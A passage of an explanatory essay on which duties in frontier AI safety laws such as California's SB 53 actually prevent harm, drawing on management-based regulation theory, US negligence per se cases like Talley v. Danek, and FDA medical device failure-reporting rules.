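# Which duties in frontier AI safety rules prevent harm, and which only record process

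## What frontier AI rules require and how a duty can prevent harm

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that takes vast amounts of data and computing power to train and that other software can build on. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1 among those of March 2025. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators count the operations used in training instead. California's SB 53, the first US state law aimed at frontier models, covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites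 estimates that three models were above that threshold in May 2026.

Legislators have very large harms in mind. Every US bill in the CSIS comparison covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model. The European Union's list is longer and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The laws mostly require developers to document and assess risks, run tests and notify someone. These duties may prevent a catastrophe or only produce paperwork.

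### Four kinds of duty

Documentation is the most familiar duty. The developer writes a document, usually called a safety framework, that explains how it looks for severe risks and what it does about them. According to the official digest of SB 53, which the news organisation CalMatters hosts, large developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. For example, a company might post a framework on its website that names the dangers it looks for and the executive who can stop a release.

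A risk assessment is a judgment about a particular model. Before a launch, a company might conclude that its new model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and that the risk is too high without extra safeguards.

Evaluation supplies evidence for that judgment. Testers might give the model a mock company network and see whether it can break in.

Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. If an outsider tampers with a model and serious harm follows, SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services.

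CSIS found that all nine sets of rules also include risk mitigation, the item that sounds most like prevention. The developer generally decides whether and when to apply a mitigation, so how much the duty protects people depends on the quality of the company's own framework and assessments.

### Precautions, results and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions have outputs, some of which hurt people.

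Rules for a meat plant can target its planning, its actions or its outputs. A rule aimed at actions prescribes the precaution, such as heating sausages to a set temperature. A rule aimed at outputs prescribes the result, such as a maximum amount of bacteria per sausage, and lets the plant choose the method. A rule aimed at planning leaves both choices to the plant, but requires it to work out where contamination could get in, pick the points in its process where it can stop it, set a limit at each point, monitor those limits and decide in advance what to do when it fails to meet one. The US Department of Agriculture issued a planning rule for meat and poultry in 1996. Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation. They argued that it works best where firms differ too much for one rule to fit them all and where a regulator cannot easily measure results.

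Frontier AI clearly has the measurement problem, because nobody can count the catastrophes a company has averted the way an inspector can count bacteria in a sausage. If a rule only forbids catastrophe, an inspector has nothing to check until one happens.

Duties to publish are harder to classify. Coglianese and Lazer do so by purpose. If the aim is to inform the public, disclosure is the goal in itself. If the aim is to make managers notice and care about the harm their firm does, disclosure is an elementary form of management-based regulation. It is elementary because the firm doesn't have to base any plan or procedure on the information it gathers. A law that makes an AI company publish its safety framework could have either aim, or both.

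### The leash and the hand that holds it

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes a full case for regulating AI through management. It criticizes the guardrail metaphor that politicians often use for AI rules, since a guardrail keeps cars on a road whose course is already known. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI has no such road, because it has uses as varied as screening for cancer, steering cars and recommending videos, engineers keep reconfiguring it, and companies know more about it than regulators do. Fixed rules can also misfire. If a regulator bans developers from using racial variables, a model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may keep the developer from finding out. Coglianese and Crum would instead have the law require a leash, meaning that the firm must keep looking for its own risks and managing them, with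 flexibility and human oversight. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar but shorter argument for the state laws, that mandated transparency suits a technology which "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

Some of these reasons for not prescribing precautions are weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Coglianese and Crum were writing about AI uses ranging from film recommendations to delivery robots. The frontier laws cover a handful of companies with rather similar products, so variety among firms is a poor reason not to prescribe precautions to them. Still, a single frontier model has a great many uses, and the technology does change quickly. Perhaps the best reason not to prescribe precautions is that legislatures cannot tell which ones work. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

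Unlike a guardrail, a leash works only when someone is holding it. Coglianese and Crum concede that without continuing oversight from a regulator, firms may "go through the motions" and produce the required analyses and plans as a formality. Somebody therefore has to audit the firms, and the rules have to specify what the auditors can see.

One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows how easily a company can assign a human overseer without getting effective oversight. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the crash that killed her. The person in the car who was supposed to take over if the system failed was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

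They also allow a few fixed rules alongside the leash, such as one requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to a user who asks about self-harm. In a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, the US National Academies likewise observed that management rules tend to operate in combination with rules against specific sources of risk, and warned regulators to consider whether they could enforce the management rules at all. The frontier AI laws contain few rules against specific sources of risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

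### From duty to harm reduction

A duty reduces harm most directly when it makes someone take a precaution they would otherwise have skipped. A duty to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft reduces harm this way if the security is effective. Planning duties can also reduce harm, but less directly, because the firm has to find a hazard through its analysis and then fix it. Coglianese and Crum cite falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness under planning rules as signs that this happens.

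Other duties give information to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator or a rival company. Bommasani and colleagues note that a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on other developers' models, so warning those developers can stop the next misuse. Whether such duties prevent harm depends on both the sender and the recipient. Bommasani and colleagues favour incident reporting, but they warn that unclear criteria can flood an agency with unhelpful reports, that the agency needs staff to investigate what arrives, and that in some fields few people report even when the law requires it. They regard transparency in general as a means to an end, "often insufficient" unless somebody can verify what the companies disclose.

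Deterrence is less straightforward. A company that must publish its safety practices and expects outsiders to check them has a reason not to cut corners where rivals and customers can see. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top". Fines also deter breaches, but the breach may not be the dangerous part of what a company does. A company that fears a penalty for late reports will send them on time, but it will not necessarily build a safer model. Courts can add pressure too, because under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking certain safety laws itself counts as a failure to take reasonable care.

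A duty prevents harm most slowly when it works by producing knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 largely in these terms. Legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy: companies design their own controls and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims. Much was still undisclosed in 2024, when the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, gave major developers an average of 31% for openness about how they mitigate risks. But new knowledge prevents harm only once a legislator, a regulator or an engineer uses it, and people may be hurt before then.

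### Four questions to put to a duty

A defender of almost any duty can argue that it prevents harm by one of these routes, so the claim needs to be tested. The four questions below are a working tool for doing that and for comparing duties across fields as different as meat packing and machine learning. They are not taken from any statute or published scheme.

1. Does the duty require an act beyond writing?
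2. Can the act be judged inadequate?
3. Does anyone with power to intervene check it?
4. Would a breach make the harm more likely?

Writing here includes filing and publishing. Testing a model, repairing a flaw and delaying a release all go beyond it.

Performance can be judged inadequate only if the rule contains a standard that careless performance would fail. US meat plants, for instance, need no advance approval for their hazard plans, but inspectors can later find a plan deficient, and a plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rule even if its records are in order. Power to intervene means the power to halt an activity, impose a fine or order a change, so someone who can only read the records lacks it. The test for a breach is whether it alone, with everything else unchanged, would put anyone in more danger.

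Consider an office building whose owner must hold a fire drill twice a year and enter each drill in a logbook.

A fire drill is an act, and whether anyone can fail it depends on how the rule is written. Coglianese, in a presentation on rule design, gave leaving a building within a designated time as an example of a required result. A drill that exceeds the time limit fails, but if the rule sets no limit, a drill counts even when half the staff sit it out. A fire inspector with the power to close the building may come to time the drill. If the owner never holds drills, people who have never used the back stairs will take longer to find them in smoke. A fire drill therefore meets every criterion if it has a time limit and an inspector.

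The logbook does much worse. Filling it in is only writing, the owner can hardly do it badly without leaving a line blank or lying, and a missing entry does not by itself slow anybody on the stairs. The logbook can still matter a good deal to the inspector, because she cannot attend every drill in the city and needs some way to decide which buildings to visit. If the entries for three drills in a row mention a jammed door on the second floor, and she reads them and orders a repair, the logbook may have saved lives. If nobody reads them, the logbook will mostly matter to lawyers after a fire. Worse, an owner can fill in the log without holding the drills, and an inspector who trusts it then knows less than she would with no log at all.

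The same written duty can therefore score differently in two places, depending on who reads the record and what they can do about it. The questions are also biased toward immediate protection, so they will undervalue a duty whose main benefit is better rules in ten years.

### Timeline of the laws

- **June 2024:** The European Union enacted its AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047.
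- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, with effect from 1 January 2026, the date in National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register with the state, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
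- **6 July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of its framework and audit duties.

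## Talley v. Danek and the law on breaking a safety statute

US courts have separated safety duties from administrative ones for decades, because an injured person can win a lawsuit much more easily by showing that the defendant broke a safety duty. Talley v. Danek, a 1999 decision about screws implanted in a woman's spine, drew the distinction in a way many other courts have followed, and it treated filing a report as an administrative duty.

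### Ordinary negligence and negligence per se

In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused her injury and that she suffered damage. The parties often dispute breach. The law expects people to behave as a reasonable person would in the same circumstances, and a jury usually decides what that required in each case.

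Under negligence per se, a statute replaces the jury's decision about what reasonable care required. In *Talley v. Danek Medical, Inc.*, Judge Niemeyer (1999) gave the example of a driver who does 40 miles an hour where the limit is 35 and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can prove breach by pointing to the speed limit, and the driver may not bring evidence that 40 was a reasonable speed on that road. The pedestrian must still prove that the breach caused her injury.

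Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow, sets two main conditions for treating a broken statute as negligence. The legislature must have meant the statute to prevent the type of accident that happened, and the victim must be one of the people it meant to protect. LSU Law's *Negligence Per Se* illustrates both with a driver who hits a child while driving at night without headlights. Headlight laws exist to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like that child. But a patient suing over a botched treatment can't rely on the physician's tax fraud, because tax laws aren't meant to prevent injuries to patients.

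The Restatement also excuses some violations. A driver who checked his lights before setting out, and so took reasonable care to comply, isn't negligent merely because a bulb failed on the way. Someone who broke the rule because obeying it would have been more dangerous isn't negligent either. The violation must also have caused the harm. If the child had run into the road at noon, the missing headlights would have made no difference.

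States differ on how far a violation goes toward proving negligence. The rule that matters for SB 53 is California's, in section 669 of its Evidence Code. The court presumes that the defendant was careless if the plaintiff proves that the defendant broke the law, that the violation caused the harm, that the law was designed to prevent that kind of harm, and that the person harmed belonged to the class the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that he did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law might reasonably have done. The section covers regulations and local ordinances as well as statutes.

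A breach that settles the question of carelessness in one state can be only evidence of it in another. Pharmacy Times' *In a case of accused negligence in a nursing home, do state regulations establish a legal standard of care?* (2008) describes a suit in which breaches of state regulations were evidence for the jury to weigh. Ohio's highest court refuses to take negligence per se duties from regulations alone, according to Bexis (2019), a lawyer for drug and device makers who blogs under that name. Goff, an insurance litigator in Atlanta, cites a 2024 federal ruling to the same effect in Nevada.

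### The Dyna-Lok Device

Janet Talley had had two operations on her lower back before October 1993, when a surgeon in Richmond, Virginia, implanted a Dyna-Lok Device to hold part of her spine still while a bone graft fused. The screws worked loose. In February 1995 the surgeon reattached the device with larger screws and grafted in more bone, but her pain returned later that year, and she sued the manufacturer, Danek Medical.

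As part of her case, Talley alleged that Danek had marketed the device for a use that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. Under federal law, a company needs FDA approval before it may sell a device in Class III, the most tightly controlled class, and a device without that approval is "adulterated". Talley argued that Danek had therefore broken the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and that breaking the Act was negligence per se in Virginia. If this argument had succeeded, she would not have had to show that a reasonable manufacturer would have designed the device differently or given a better warning.

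The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected the argument. In a passage that the Tennessee courts later quoted at length, it held that a statute does not set a standard of care if it "merely imposes an administrative requirement", such as a duty to obtain a licence or to file a report in support of a regulatory scheme. This is true even if the scheme as a whole is meant to keep the public safe. The court considered the approval rule "only a tool to facilitate administration" of the scheme, unlike a substantive requirement that a device be safe and effective.

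Talley seemed to have a precedent in *Orthopedic Equipment Co. v. Eutsler* (1960), in which the Fourth Circuit had found negligence per se in a breach of the same federal Act. A manufacturer had stamped a surgical nail as fitting a 9mm hole, but it was too big. It would not fit properly when the surgeon tried to drive it into the patient's thigh bone, and the patient lost the use of his leg. In Talley's case, the court compared the wrong label to speeding, since each breaks a specific rule that protects other people, and compared selling a device without approval to driving without a licence.

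The two cases show that duties within a single safety Act can differ in kind, so a court has to classify each one separately. Both duties involved documents, one a label and the other an approval. The label counted because the surgeon acted on it, and with the wrong number on it he was bound to choose the wrong nail.

Talley's ordinary negligence claim also failed. The trial court found that she had no admissible evidence that Danek had been careless, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the judgment.

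### King and Iacangelo

In March 2000 the Tennessee Court of Appeals decided *King v. Danek*, in which other patients with Danek implants made much the same argument. Their claims that the product was defective were already in difficulty, because their main expert criticised spinal screws in general but could not identify a fault in the devices these patients had received. Negligence per se would have let them prove carelessness without identifying such a fault. Judge Alan Glenn, writing for the court, agreed with *Talley* and dismissed the negligence per se claim.

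The patients cited Tennessee cases in which breaking a law had been enough. One involved a city building code that required landlords to install electric outlets properly and keep them in safe working condition. Another involved laws against serving alcohol to people under 21. Glenn replied that those laws had substantive content, because they specified what a landlord or a bar had to do to keep people from getting hurt, and that the patients had not tried to show that the approval rules did anything similar.

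He also noted that a surgeon, rather than the manufacturer, chose the device for the patient. Doctors may lawfully use a device in ways the FDA has not approved (off-label use), and the FDA had recognised this use of spinal screws as the national standard of care. Even if Danek had broken the marketing rules, it was unclear how that had led any surgeon to use the device. A federal court in Nebraska had made this point the year before in *Uribe v. Sofamor*, where the patient had no evidence linking the surgeon's choice to the lack of approval.

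Five months after *King*, the same court applied it to more spinal implant suits in *Gretchen Bish, et al. v. Smith & Nephew Richards, Inc., et al* (Crawford, 2000). A breach that fails as negligence per se can sometimes still be admitted as ordinary evidence, but in one of these suits the court upheld an order keeping the FDA material from the jury. Crawford reasoned that a device's FDA approval status did not by itself tend to show that it was defective, and that days of testimony about federal procedure would confuse the jurors.

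*Iacangelo v. Georgetown University* contains the fullest statement of the causation problem. Between 1998 and 1999, a doctor at Georgetown's hospital in Washington injected two substances into Karyn Kerris's brain to treat an abnormal tangle of blood vessels. According to the plaintiffs, she grew lethargic after the third procedure, stopped eating and communicating, and eventually became catatonic. The FDA had not approved either substance. The plaintiffs argued that using them was negligence per se because the federal Act forbids people to receive or deal in "adulterated" or "misbranded" devices.

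Magistrate Judge Alan Kay let that claim stand, but District Judge Friedman (2009), in *Iacangelo et al v. Georgetown University et al*, threw it out. He agreed with the plaintiffs that the section obviously governs behaviour, but so does almost every statute. The claim depended on whether Congress had made a judgment about how much care to take. In his view it had not, because the section, as the plaintiffs used it, only restated the approval requirement as a prohibition.

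He then turned to causation. The two substances counted as adulterated or misbranded only because they lacked approval, not because anyone had examined them and found them dangerous. The lack of approval therefore did not cause the patient's injuries. Friedman compared it to driving without a licence, quoting a standard torts textbook's point that the act of driving causes the collision and the absence of the licence "of course does not".

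Bexis points out that a plaintiff must therefore prove causation twice, first that the violation made a difference and then that the product caused the harm. He also lists more than twenty other decisions in which claims under the federal Act failed for the same licensing reason. The list isn't a neutral sample, because he defended some of the spinal screw cases himself and was collecting decisions for other defence lawyers to use, but it does show that *Talley* was not an outlier.

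### The vagueness objection

A statute can also fail because it is too vague. In *Chadbourne v. Kappaz*, a 2001 decision that Bexis quotes, the District of Columbia's highest court held that a statute must set "specific guidelines to govern behavior" rather than just repeat the general duty to take reasonable care.

This objection is nearly the opposite of the licensing objection, although both get claims dismissed. A rule supports negligence per se only if it is both about care and definite. "Obtain approval before you sell" is definite, since anyone can check whether a company has complied, but it doesn't specify how to make a safe device. "Keep residents safe" is about safety, but a jury still has to work out what a reasonable nursing home would have done.

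The Fourth Circuit's example of a substantive requirement, that a device be safe and effective, might well be too vague for a jury to apply. The jury would need to know how safe and effective the device must be, and for which patients. Several courts have found the ban on "adulterated" products too vague in the same way.

Judges and lawyers do not always distinguish the two objections. Bexis places Friedman's ruling in *Iacangelo* about midway between them. That seems doubtful, because Friedman's reasoning on the standard of care is almost entirely about the administrative character of the approval rule.

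Admitting too many laws can also be a problem. In *McNeil Pharmaceutical v. Hawkins* (1996), a suit over a death from liver failure, the trial court admitted dozens of drug statutes and regulations as possible standards of care. The District of Columbia's highest court reversed because the trial judge should first have checked which of them applied and whether jurors could understand them without help from the court or an expert.

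Ohio's rule of accepting only statutes makes the vagueness objection worse for plaintiffs. Bexis notes that regulations are ordinarily much more detailed than statutes, and so less vague. The rule therefore excludes the texts most likely to be definite enough.

### A ten-day deadline

Device approval is a fairly easy case under the distinction in *Talley*. A Tennessee rule about prescriptions is harder because it looks like an administrative check but requires a doctor to review a particular patient's treatment.

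Amy Rose Watkins was 27 and recovering from surgery when she developed an infection. On 18 February 2003 she went to her doctor's office for the pain. A physician assistant (someone who treats patients under a doctor's supervision) prescribed three weeks of Demerol, an opioid, to take four times a day along with a second painkiller, Stadol. About two weeks later she called the office about nausea and vomiting, and she died that day of combined drug intoxication. State rules required the supervising doctor, Travis Pardue, to review within ten days any controlled drugs his assistant prescribed. The Tennessee Department of Health censured him for not complying.

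Her husband sued and asked to add a claim of negligence per se. The trial judge refused, reasoning that the rule set no standard of care. In December 2009 the Court of Appeals reversed, finding that the rule "constitutes a standard of care" (quoted in The Duncan Law Firm's *medical malpractice plaintiff survives*, 2009). According to Rainey Kizer's *Increased Liability for Physicians over NP’s and PA’s*, a law firm's summary of the decision, the plaintiff therefore did not need an expert to show that the doctor had fallen short of that standard.

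The decision is easy to defend. The rule names who must act, on what and by when, and it requires a doctor to look at the chart while there may still be time to change the treatment. It clearly passes the first two of the four questions used here to test a duty, because it demands more than writing and a doctor can do it badly, for example by carelessly missing a dangerous dose. The check by someone with power is weaker, since the Department's censure came only after the death.

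The Court of Appeals left the husband to prove that the breach had made the harm more likely. Cottrell (2012) reports in *John Mark Watkins, Surviving Spouse of Amy Rose Watkins v. Affiliated Internists* that Pardue swore he would have changed nothing if he had reviewed the chart on time. An expert for the husband answered that a prudent doctor would have stopped the Demerol, because the dose was large, Watkins had a history of actual or suspected seizures, and she was also taking Stadol. He added that she would probably have survived if the drug had been stopped by 4 March, fourteen days after the prescription. The trial judge excluded the expert's statement because it came after the deadline for naming experts, and ruled for Pardue.

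A doctor could defend himself by swearing that his own review would have been useless, which is a little disturbing, but he was right about how such duties work. A review protects a patient only if the reviewer would notice the danger and act on it, and a deadline for the review cannot guarantee either.

### The nursing home regulations

The Tennessee Supreme Court ruled in a case about another patient, Martha French, before the husband's second appeal was decided. French had suffered two strokes and could not move herself when she entered Stratford House, a nursing home in Chattanooga, in April 2003. She had no pressure sores. Her care plan called for staff to turn her every two hours, keep her clean and dry, and give her enough food and water. By late July she was in hospital with several infected sores, and she died there. Her death certificate listed sepsis as the cause, though an expert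 for the home blamed the hospital's treatment.

Nursing assistants testified that there were too few of them to do what the plan required. They said the home put on extra staff when state inspectors came and cut back afterwards. They also said staff filled in charts ahead of time, and one recalled a secretary completing the blank ones "so that they were all complete". French's doctor at the home concluded that her sores were unavoidable, relying on her chart, which showed that staff had turned her every two hours. If the testimony is right, the chart misled the person best placed to question her care.

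Her daughter alleged negligence per se under state and federal nursing home regulations. Two of the objections described above seemed to apply to her claim. In *Conley v. Life Care Centers* (2007), the Tennessee Court of Appeals had called the same federal regulations too vague and general for a jury to apply. The regulations were also written as conditions, the federal ones for qualifying for payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and the state ones for holding a licence.

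Writing for the majority in *Estate of Martha S. French v. Stratford House et al.*, Justice Wade (2011) nonetheless let part of the claim go ahead. He classed a mistake in deciding how often a patient needs turning as malpractice, because that decision takes medical skill. Failing to turn her as often as her care plan says is ordinary negligence, because jurors can judge it from everyday experience. He ruled out negligence per se for the malpractice claims. Tennessee's malpractice statute generally forbids courts to presume negligence, and it measures doctors by the practice of their own or a similar community, a local standard that a national regulation cannot supply.

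Wade allowed French to rely on the regulations for ordinary negligence. She was one of the people they were meant to protect, and her injuries were of the type they were meant to prevent, since both sets deal with pressure sores. Wade conceded in a footnote that the regulations were conditions of licensing and payment, but this did not change the result. He also acknowledged that searching through "voluminous regulations" might not be the most direct way to prove to a jury that a home was careless.

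*French* is compatible with *Talley* but limits how broadly the earlier case applies. A duty to hold a licence is administrative. The conditions attached to a licence may still govern how the holder treats people, and breaking them can hurt someone in a way that lacking the licence does not. A court would miss this difference if it treated every licensing rule as administrative.

Justice Koch (2011) dissented in part in *Estate of Martha S. French v. Stratford House et al*. He thought the whole case was malpractice, because lay jurors could not tell without experts whether the home had enough staff or whether better care would have prevented the sores. Even if some of it were ordinary negligence, he saw "significant legal and factual grounds" against borrowing a standard from rules on licensing and federal payment. His first point is strong, because jurors can easily see that nobody turned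 a patient but would surely struggle to tell whether turning her would have saved her life.

The ruling ended the Watkins case. In September 2012 Cottrell, writing for the Court of Appeals, held that *French* barred the husband's claim because supervising a prescription is a medical matter, and she affirmed the judgment for Pardue. She did not find that the ten-day rule lacked a standard of care. Because of Tennessee's malpractice statute, a precise deadline could not support negligence per se, though a large and much vaguer body of nursing home rules could.

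### Whether the line is too narrow

Courts applying negligence per se ask whether a law sets a standard of conduct that a jury can apply, not whether the law works. In *Talley*, the Fourth Circuit said it did not mean "to trivialize" violations of approval rules, which it called essential to a scheme that serves important interests. Approval of drugs and devices may save a great many lives, but selling one without approval would still not be negligence per se.

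The mismatch arises because approval protects people by keeping bad products off the market. The patients who benefit never receive the product that would have hurt them, so they have no reason to sue. A patient who does sue has received one particular device, and the screws in her back would have been the same with or without FDA approval. Approval looks like paperwork when judged on that device alone, but like protection when judged on all the devices that might reach patients if none needed approval. Anyone who asks whether breaching a duty would make harm more likely faces the same problem, because the answer can depend on whether they consider one case or many.

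Device approval does rather well on the other working questions. It generally requires clinical testing as well as an application, and the FDA can find the evidence inadequate and refuse to let the product be sold. So *Talley* is a poor guide to which duties are useful, though a better one to which breaches can substitute for proof of carelessness in a particular lawsuit.

Some judges have thought the line too narrow even for that purpose. When Kay let the claim in *Iacangelo* stand, he relied mainly on a 2001 Pennsylvania decision, *Cabiroy v. Scipione*, and found a discernible standard of care in the ban on adulterated and misbranded devices. The driving licence comparison can also be challenged. Some people have no licence because they let it lapse, and others because they failed the test. If someone who could never have passed runs somebody over, the licensing rule arguably existed to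 prevent that crash.

Courts could handle approval in the same way, by letting a patient try to prove that the FDA would have refused the device and dismissing her case if she failed. This is close to what the Court of Appeals did in 2009 for Amy Watkins's husband, who had to show that a timely review would have changed her treatment. One objection is that a jury can predict what a doctor would do with a chart more easily than what a federal agency would do with an application. Another is that Talley would probably have lost anyway, since the FDA later moved spinal screws into a less tightly controlled class, which Niemeyer took as a sign that they were safe to market. The second objection is a good reason to reject her claim, but a much weaker reason to hold that a missing approval can never count.

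The part of the rule about reports has even weaker support. Nobody in *Talley* accused Danek of failing to file a report, so the court did not need to decide the point. It cited its earlier decision in *Ridge v. Cessna*, which concerned aviation rules, including one that required pilots who departed from a rule in an emergency to send a written report if asked. That report comes too late to prevent the emergency, but other reports arrive in time to help somebody. For example, a doctor's report of a dangerous individual serves as a warning, and LSU Law suggests that doctors who ignore laws on such reporting could face negligence per se claims.

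Older drug cases also point the other way, and the Tennessee courts addressed several of them in *King*. In *Stanton v. Astra* (1983), a drug company had never applied for approval of a new drug and had not told the FDA about any of more than 200 adverse reactions. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967), a company had told the FDA that half of its test animals died when all of them had. Both courts allowed federal drug rules as evidence of the standard of care. Glenn distinguished such cases because the violations were clear and involved only a few easily understood statutes.

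That answer is only partly convincing. The legal status of the spinal screws was certainly less clear, because surgeons could lawfully use them off-label. But never applying for approval, as in *Stanton*, is a clear breach of the kind of duty *Talley* calls administrative. And if a company hides 200 bad reactions, the agency cannot warn the next patient's doctor about them. Patients have since made the same argument about malfunction reports that device makers never filed.

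## Whether reports of medical device failures protect patients

When a medical device may have killed or seriously injured someone in the United States, its manufacturer must report this to the FDA. Under *Talley*, that duty would be administrative. Several patients have since argued that they were hurt because a manufacturer failed to report, and courts disagree about whether they can sue. The reporting system receives more than a million reports a year, but there is less evidence than one might expect about whether they protect anyone.

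### Who reports what, and when

The federal rule (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*) requires a manufacturer to report any information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, even if nobody has been harmed. For example, if an infusion pump runs far too fast while the bag holds only saline, the patient may be fine, but the manufacturer has to report the fault because it could kill someone on morphine.

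Manufacturers usually have 30 calendar days to report an event. Under *21 CFR Part 803*, that period begins as soon as any of their employees learns of the event. Importers and hospitals have their own duties, and FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the duties of all three.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
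| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

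Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, though they may do so voluntarily. The hospital rules do not cover doctors' offices. If a nurse catches a faulty pump before it harms a patient, the FDA may never learn of it unless somebody chooses to tell the agency or the manufacturer. Since 2018, some manufacturers have been able to report malfunctions in quarterly summaries.

The manufacturer must investigate each event and evaluate its cause, so the duty requires more than writing a report. The investigation may be the part of the rule that protects patients most, because an engineer who finds a fault can start fixing it before the agency notices a pattern.

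The FDA has plenty of power once it knows of a problem, including court orders, civil penalties, seizure of the device and criminal prosecution (Pelander, 2018, in *Conklin v. Medtronic*). It can also withdraw a device's approval, and must do so if it finds the device unsafe or ineffective when used as labelled.

### Burns from a leaking device

The HydroThermAblator treated heavy uterine bleeding by circulating saline at 194°F (90°C) through the uterus until the lining came away. In October 2006, hot liquid leaked during Jan Hughes's treatment and gave her second-degree burns. According to *Hughes v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (Davis, 2011), the manufacturer reported all third-degree burns and no first-degree ones. It reported a second-degree burn only if the burn was extensive, affected both internal and external tissue, or needed more than treatment the patient could give herself,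 such as cream or ointment.

Charles Kyper, a former FDA official who gave evidence for Hughes, thought this broke the rule. The device's label apparently warned only of burns caused by user error, so he considered a leak without user error to be a malfunction that the company had to report, even if the burn was mild.

The company disclosed its criteria to the FDA in its annual reports from 2002 to 2008, and again in 2004 after the agency asked how it chose which burns to report. According to a company representative, an FDA official directed it to stop using the criteria in 2008. From 2002 until Hughes's injury, the company filed 62 reports, 53 of them about leaks or burns. Between the change in 2008 and July 2009, it filed 495, including 247 about leaks or burns. It recalled the device on 31 July 2009.

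The only evidence that the reports led to the recall is that they came before it. The recall was voluntary, Davis does not give the company's reasons, and Hughes had been suing since March 2008. The FDA had the criteria for at least four years before it objected, and the device burned Hughes during that time. Kyper explained that the agency often relies on voluntary measures because formal enforcement is expensive and slow.

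### A pump with hidden risks

Richard Stengel's case is a clearer example of harm from a failure to report, although the facts come from his own complaint, which the judges assumed to be true for the appeal. In October 2000 a surgeon implanted a Medtronic SynchroMed pump in his abdomen to deliver pain relief into his spine. He collapsed in February 2005, and the device left him permanently paraplegic. *Stengel v. Medtronic Incorporated* (Fletcher and Watford, 2013) recounts that Medtronic had learned of new risks before his collapse and had not reported them. FDA inspectors discovered this at a Medtronic facility in late 2006 and early 2007, and the agency sent a warning letter in July 2007. Medtronic wrote to doctors in January 2008 and recalled the device that March.

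About a year passed between the inspection and the letter to doctors. At that pace, the FDA would have needed the reports by around the start of 2004 for a letter to go out before Stengel collapsed, and it is unclear whether Medtronic knew enough by then. The letter would also have helped him only if his doctors had acted on his already implanted pump.

The FDA learned of the missing reports only because it sent inspectors. When a company files no reports, the FDA cannot tell from that alone whether the company had anything to report, so a reporting duty needs some independent way to detect missing reports.

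### Why patients sue over reports

Federal law mostly blocks claims that a manufacturer failed to warn a patient's doctor, though a patient would more naturally complain about that than about a failure to report to the FDA. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has held that the duties juries enforce in injury suits count as requirements. Watford, writing for himself and six colleagues in Stengel's case, explained that FDA rules allowed Medtronic to warn doctors directly about new dangers but did not require it to, so a state duty to warn them would have added to federal law. The rules did require Medtronic to report to the FDA, so the Stengels had to base their claim on that duty.

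A second barrier comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), which also concerned spinal screws. The FDA had twice refused to clear AcroMed's device for use in the spine. AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into plates and screws, renamed the parts and applied to sell them for arm and leg bones, which the FDA allowed. Patients who had the screws in their spines argued that the agency would have refused if the two companies had been honest about the intended use.

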